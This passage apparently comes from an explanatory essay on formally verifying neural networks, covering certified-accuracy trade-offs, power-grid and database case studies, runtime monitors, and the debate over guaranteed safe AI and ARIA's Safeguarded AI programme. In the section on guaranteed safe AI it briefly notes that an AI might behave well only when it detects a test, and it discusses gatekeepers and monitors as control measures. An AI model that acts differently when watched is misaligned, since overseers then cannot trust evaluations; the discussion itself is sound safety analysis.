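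Verification also needs a precise statement of what to prove. The largest of four numbers and a correctly closed bracket both have exact definitions. The sentiment classifiers had to give the same answer when the numbers representing a word changed slightly, which only roughly captures replacing the word with a synonym. Nobody has a formula for whether an answer is honest or harmful. An engineer could train a second network to judge this and use its output as the specification, but the specification would then contain every mistake the second network makes.

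## Deciding whether the guarantee is worth its cost

A guarantee is worth paying for only if it rules out a harm that somebody fears and nothing cheaper would do the same. An engineer can settle most of this with a few small experiments:

1. Write the property down as a verification query. If nobody can write it, no training method will help.
2. Look for a harmful case that the property permits, and for a useless network that satisfies it.
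3. Train an ordinary network and a certifiable one on the same data. Compare their accuracy, training time and verification time.
4. Price the alternatives, such as more testing, a runtime monitor, or a simple verified component around an unverified network.
5. Decide what happens to inputs on which the proof fails.

### Whether the property captures the harm

Some provable properties are too weak to matter. Suppose a network predicts how long a disk request will take, and the property is that a longer queue never lowers the prediction. A network that always predicts the same delay satisfies this property.

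The set of allowed inputs can also be wrong. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, trained two networks to classify the state of a simulated power grid as safe or unsafe. They computed how much wind power the grid could take before each network classified every state as unsafe. The limits were 97.4% and 99.12% of the wind farm's capacity, but these limits relied on states with no load to use the power. When the query required generation to equal load, the limits fell to 90.3% and 89.0%. The true limit was 92.5%.

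A proof about a network may also guarantee little about the whole product. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that networks usually sit inside larger systems with their own specifications. Someone still has to show that the property proved for the network implies the system's specification.

### Cheaper sources of assurance

Testing is enough when people can tolerate a small failure rate and future inputs will resemble the tests. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver stepping in, and concludes that the car probably fails less than once per million miles. The evidence is weaker than that, because a car that averages one failure per million miles still has a 37% chance of passing the test. The usual 95% upper confidence limit would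 be about three failures per million miles. Even this limit assumes that conditions stay the same, and the paper notes that other drivers may become more aggressive around such cars. Testing is also weak evidence that a system will withstand an attacker.

A runtime monitor with a backup controller can provide a proof without anyone verifying the network, whatever its size. For example, a vehicle that never exceeds 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared can always stop within 40 metres. The monitor measures the distance to a stationary obstacle every 0.1 seconds, and the vehicle covers at most 2 metres between measurements. If the network keeps control only while the measured distance is at least 42 metres, and the backup controller brakes below that, the vehicle always stops in time. But on ice, where the brakes might manage only 2 metres per second squared, stopping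 takes 100 metres and the proof no longer applies. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore also want the monitor to check for signs that the model of the world is wrong.

Overriding bad outputs doesn't always work. Wei, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Building Verified Neural Networks for Computer Systems with Ouroboros*, give the example of a scheduler that must never leave a job waiting forever. In that case, it is unclear which single decision an override should correct. Override rules also slow down networks that engineers chose for their speed, and someone has to update the rules when the network changes.

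### Acting only on certified answers

Suppose an operator acts on a prediction only if a verifier proves that it stays the same within the radius, and refers every other case to a person. Take the SABR network from the middle of Kaulen and colleagues' trade-off curve, with 81.96% clean and 64.11% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. Out of 10,000 unaltered images:

- 6,411 get a correct answer with a certificate, so the operator acts on them.
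- 1,785 get a correct answer without a certificate, so a person has to look at them.
- 1,804 get a wrong answer, and any number of these may have certificates too.

The person therefore receives between 1,785 and 3,589 cases. At the low end, which is the worst case for accuracy, all 1,804 wrong answers are certified, and 22% of the answers the operator acts on are wrong. Certified accuracy doesn't show where in this range a network falls, because it counts only correct answers, so developers should also report how many wrong answers are certified. An ordinary network would refer no cases and make about 870 mistakes on the same images, so an operator who doesn't expect attacks may well prefer it.

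A network's answer can be provably stable and still wrong. One of the power-grid networks provably classified as safe every state in which all generation and load stayed within 32.7% of their range, but sampling showed that unsafe states begin at 31.7%.

An attacker can also increase the number of referrals by nudging an image towards a decision boundary, where the certificate fails. Only images that are provably robust at twice the radius ε are safe from this, since every point within ε of the attacked image lies within 2ε of the original.

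The certificate also has to be computed in time to be useful. Kaulen and colleagues' verification runs averaged about 47 seconds per image for MTL-IBP networks, which would be far too slow for a vehicle. A Lipschitz certificate takes only one run of the network. Another option is to certify whole regions of inputs in advance. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis suggest that a grid operator could use a network only for the range of inputs where its answers are provably accurate. This requires an independent way to compute the right answers across that range, which conventional optimisation can sometimes provide for power grids.

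### Power grids

Grid operators have to check that the system would survive the loss of any one major line. On a simulated 14-node grid, checking one state took 0.22 seconds with conventional methods and 0.00007 seconds with a neural network. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis made such neural networks easier to verify by gradually setting 80% of the weights to zero and retraining.

On a 9-node grid, making the network sparse lowered accuracy from 98.3% to 97.8% and cut the average time to compute a certified region from 5.5 seconds to 0.3. The time for one of the harder queries fell from 473 seconds to 2.1. On a 162-node grid, the solver found no answer for the dense network in 50 minutes but took 22 seconds for the sparse one, which was also slightly more accurate (99.7% against 99.3%). The solver proved that the sparse network rejects every state in which all generators run below 65.2% of their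 allowed range, compared with a true limit of 66.2%.

Verification also helped to improve accuracy. Retraining the sparse 9-node network on 1,152 counterexamples raised its accuracy from 97.8% to 99.5%.

A harder 162-node test, with uncertain supply and demand, shows why overall accuracy can mislead. The network was 90.5% accurate, but an operator would rely on its verdicts that a state is safe, and 609 of the 3,757 states it classified as safe (16%) were unsafe.

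### Databases and operating systems

Wei and colleagues rebuilt five networks that other researchers had proposed for use inside computer systems. Their tool, Ouroboros, trains a network, runs a verifier, adds the counterexamples it finds and similar inputs to the training data, and repeats until the proof succeeds. If a counterexample has no known correct answer, the tool penalises the size of the violation, so if the output must stay below 10, the penalty is max(f(x) − 10, 0).

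| Task | Property proved | Training time in seconds, ordinary → verified | Accuracy, ordinary → verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a record in a database | The predicted position is within 1,000 places for every possible key | 34 → 47 | Not compared |
| Predict how long a program will need a block of memory | The prediction is at most one category off | 5 → 25 | 86.0% → 87.6% |
| Estimate how many rows a database query returns | A narrower query never gets a larger estimate | 19 → 43 | 88.9% → 88.0% |
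| Predict disk delays | The prediction never falls as the queue grows | 3 → 47 | 96.1% → 97.7% |
| Test whether an item belongs to a set | At most 2.5% of outside items pass | 1 → 474 | 99.9% → 99.5% |

The guarantees reduce accuracy by less than one point and add a few minutes of training. These networks are small, with at most 13 inputs, and the properties are exact because the designers know what a database index should do.

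For two of the tasks, though, conventional data structures were better at answering single requests. A B-tree, the standard database index, took 195 nanoseconds to find a record, while the verified network took 351 microseconds, about 1,800 times as long. A conventional Bloom filter tested set membership in 3 microseconds, compared with 85 for the network, used a fifth as much memory and wrongly accepted fewer items from outside the set. The network index handled more requests per second than the B-tree when it processed them in bulk on a graphics processor. According to *NN4SysBench*, a later set of test problems from the same field, verification tools still offer limited support for such networks.

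### Aircraft and other controllers

Katz and colleagues' proofs about ACAS Xu concerned single pieces of advice, but the safety of a flight depends on a sequence of them. A study listed beside *Building Verified Neural Networks for Computer Systems with Ouroboros* in the US National Science Foundation's repository covers the full loop, with the aircraft's motion, five of the 45 networks and the logic that switches between them. It proved the aircraft safe in all ten scenarios, even when its starting position was uncertain. The proofs cover only one intruder at the same altitude. They required no change to the networks, so the only extra work was verification.

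Another study describes ART, which trains networks to satisfy safety properties from the start. It repeatedly splits the input space, choosing splits by how much they help the proof, and draws training data from the resulting pieces. On ACAS Xu data, it enforced the properties with little loss of accuracy.

For a controller that has to steer a system to a target, an engineer can train a certificate alongside the controller. The classic example is a Lyapunov function V, which acts like a measure of height. It is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and

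V(next state) < V(current state)

for every state in the region except the target. If V is continuous and the system can't leave the region, it must settle at the target. For a system that halves its distance x from the target at each step, V(x) = x² works, because V falls to a quarter of its value each time. When both the controller and V are networks, a verifier looks for states where V fails to fall, and training continues on those states.

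Ammann points out in *Safeguarded AI*, a research plan from May 2026, that checking a certificate takes far less computation than finding one. Using a certificate also requires a second network and an accurate model of the system's motion, and the search for a certificate can fail. A related method, which bounds the system's possible paths instead of using a certificate, produced verified controllers for systems with 2 to 17 variables, but its training loop isn't guaranteed to finish.

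### Interpretable models for high-stakes decisions

Each of these systems does one job, and much of the dispute is about how widely such methods can be applied. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that courts, hospitals and lenders should use models simple enough to understand. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. COMPAS takes more than 130 inputs, but a model with three rules, based only on age and past crimes, predicts about as accurately. Using more inputs also makes mistakes more likely. If each of 130 entries has a 1% chance of a typing error, 73% of forms contain at least one.

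*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) explains why simple models can do well. When outcomes are partly random, as with crime or disease, many different models are about equally accurate. A large enough set of good models usually contains some simple ones, because simple functions can approximate complicated ones. The argument doesn't extend to images and text, where the input almost completely determines the right answer. Rudin accepts that complex neural networks dominate there.

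Rudin wants people to understand the model and doesn't ask for formal proofs, but a model with three rules also takes almost no time to verify. So for decisions based on tables of records, it makes sense to start with a small model and require evidence before replacing it with a network.

### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

Dalrymple and colleagues make the case for proofs about much more general systems. Their "guaranteed safe AI" has three parts: a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the specification holds in that model or bounds the probability of a violation. They argue that testing can't rule out that an AI behaves well only when it detects a test.

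The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, by the maintainer of a widely used software-testing library, argues that even small language models have billions of parameters, far more than verifiers can handle. It also argues that a world model only moves the problem, because someone then has to show that the world model matches reality.

Supporters have a good reply to the first objection. In many of their designs, the verifier checks what the AI produces, such as a plan or a program, rather than the AI's weights. Checking a proposal against a model of the world may be easier than verifying the system that made it, just as the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well.

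The second objection is harder to answer. Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, points out that engineers used formal verification on the software of NASA's Perseverance Mars lander. The proof covered bugs in the code but not the landing itself, and in one analysis software accounts for only about 20% of the risk in Mars missions. Dickson expects the same limit for AI, where proofs would at best cover rough models of the world over short periods.

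Dalrymple and colleagues propose a system that verifies, for any DNA sequence to be synthesised, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a set bound. Dickson replies that predicting what a new virus would do requires simulating a human body for years, while a leading simulation in 2022 covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. A reply to Dickson's essay calls this a straw man, because a synthesiser could instead come with a proof that it cannot make certain known pathogens. Such a proof looks feasible, but it would not cover new pathogens, and Dickson's objection still applies to the broader proposal.

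Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. Dickson answers that structural engineers' models produce estimates, and that no engineered system in the physical world comes with a proof that it won't fail. The two sides are closer than they appear, because the definition of guaranteed safe AI allows bounds on probability, though such a bound is only as reliable as the world model used to calculate it.

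### How the programme has changed

Safeguarded AI, a programme funded by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), set out to put these ideas into practice. It originally aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should be used only through a verified "gatekeeper", and to fund a team to train AI systems for the purpose. According to *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), ARIA's interview with Dalrymple, the agency dropped the plan to fund a team because general AI models had improved so quickly that Dalrymple expected them to acquire many of the needed skills anyway.

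By May 2026, Ammann thought timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme moved the £18 million planned for training AI into tools for writing and checking proofs, and it now starts with cybersecurity. One candidate project is a formally verified firewall. A project by DARPA, the US defence research agency, is a strong precedent. Its verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a helicopter.

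This is a retreat to problems where Dickson's objections are weakest, since a firewall's behaviour can be specified exactly without a model of human biology. Dickson predicted that AI would help with proofs sooner than with specifications and world models. Under the new plan, AI would do much of the proving while people concentrate on auditing specifications and assumptions, which is consistent with that prediction. Dickson also raised the problem of how an outsider can know that a proof describes the system actually in use, and Ammann treats this as an open problem.

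### Who pays, and when a capability gap decides the matter

Developers pay for the extra training, and operators pay for verification and referrals. Customers put up with the additional mistakes. The benefit may go to someone else, such as a bystander who avoids an accident.

Suppose a certifiable network makes nine more mistakes per hundred cases than an ordinary one, and each mistake costs £10. The guarantee then costs 90p per case. If an accident costs £10,000, the guarantee pays for itself by preventing one in about every 11,000 cases. But if bystanders bear the cost of accidents, the operator saves nothing by preventing them and will choose the ordinary network.

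Dalrymple and colleagues expect guarantees to take less effort over time because developers can reuse specifications and verification tools, whereas they have to repeat a full set of tests for each new system. This is plausible for the tools, but reusing them doesn't prevent the loss of accuracy in each certifiable network, and each retrained network still needs a new proof.

A design is unsuitable if its capability gap leaves the network unable to do the job, whatever its guarantee. For the grid and database networks, the gap was a point or less, which was acceptable. For general-purpose language models, the gap is currently too large, because formal proofs don't yet cover them and weight-sparse versions need far more computation. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the speaker likewise expects verified software to be uncompetitive with general AI at the tasks machine learning does best.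 The speaker also doubts that developers could keep AI limited to safe tools, because a simple loop that gets the next action from a tool and carries it out makes the tool an agent. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that partial successes, such as verified security software, are useful even if the larger plan fails.

Liability would change the choice in the accident example by making the operator pay the £10,000. The operator would then look for the cheapest way to prevent the accident, which might be a monitor and good brakes rather than a certifiable network. Liability is also a weak incentive to prevent disasters too large for any company to pay for.

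A company that accepts weaker performance alone is at a disadvantage, and a common rule removes that disadvantage against competitors who must also follow it. The case of COMPAS suggests that a rule may be needed even when interpretable models are just as accurate. Rudin argues that companies can charge for predictions from a secret model but not for a public model made up of three rules, and sees policy as the only way around this. A court system that required interpretable models would lose little or no accuracy.

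In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark argues that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as it is illegal to sell a drug without them. Tegmark defends this partly by arguing that safety proofs are possible, and describes a program that extracted the algorithm from a network trained to add numbers and proved it correct for all numbers. That network is far simpler than a general-purpose model. If a law demanded such proofs today, no developer of a general-purpose model could comply, so the law would amount to a ban. Companies in countries without the law would keep their advantage. This is a serious obstacle because, in Ammann's view, timely international agreement has become less likely.
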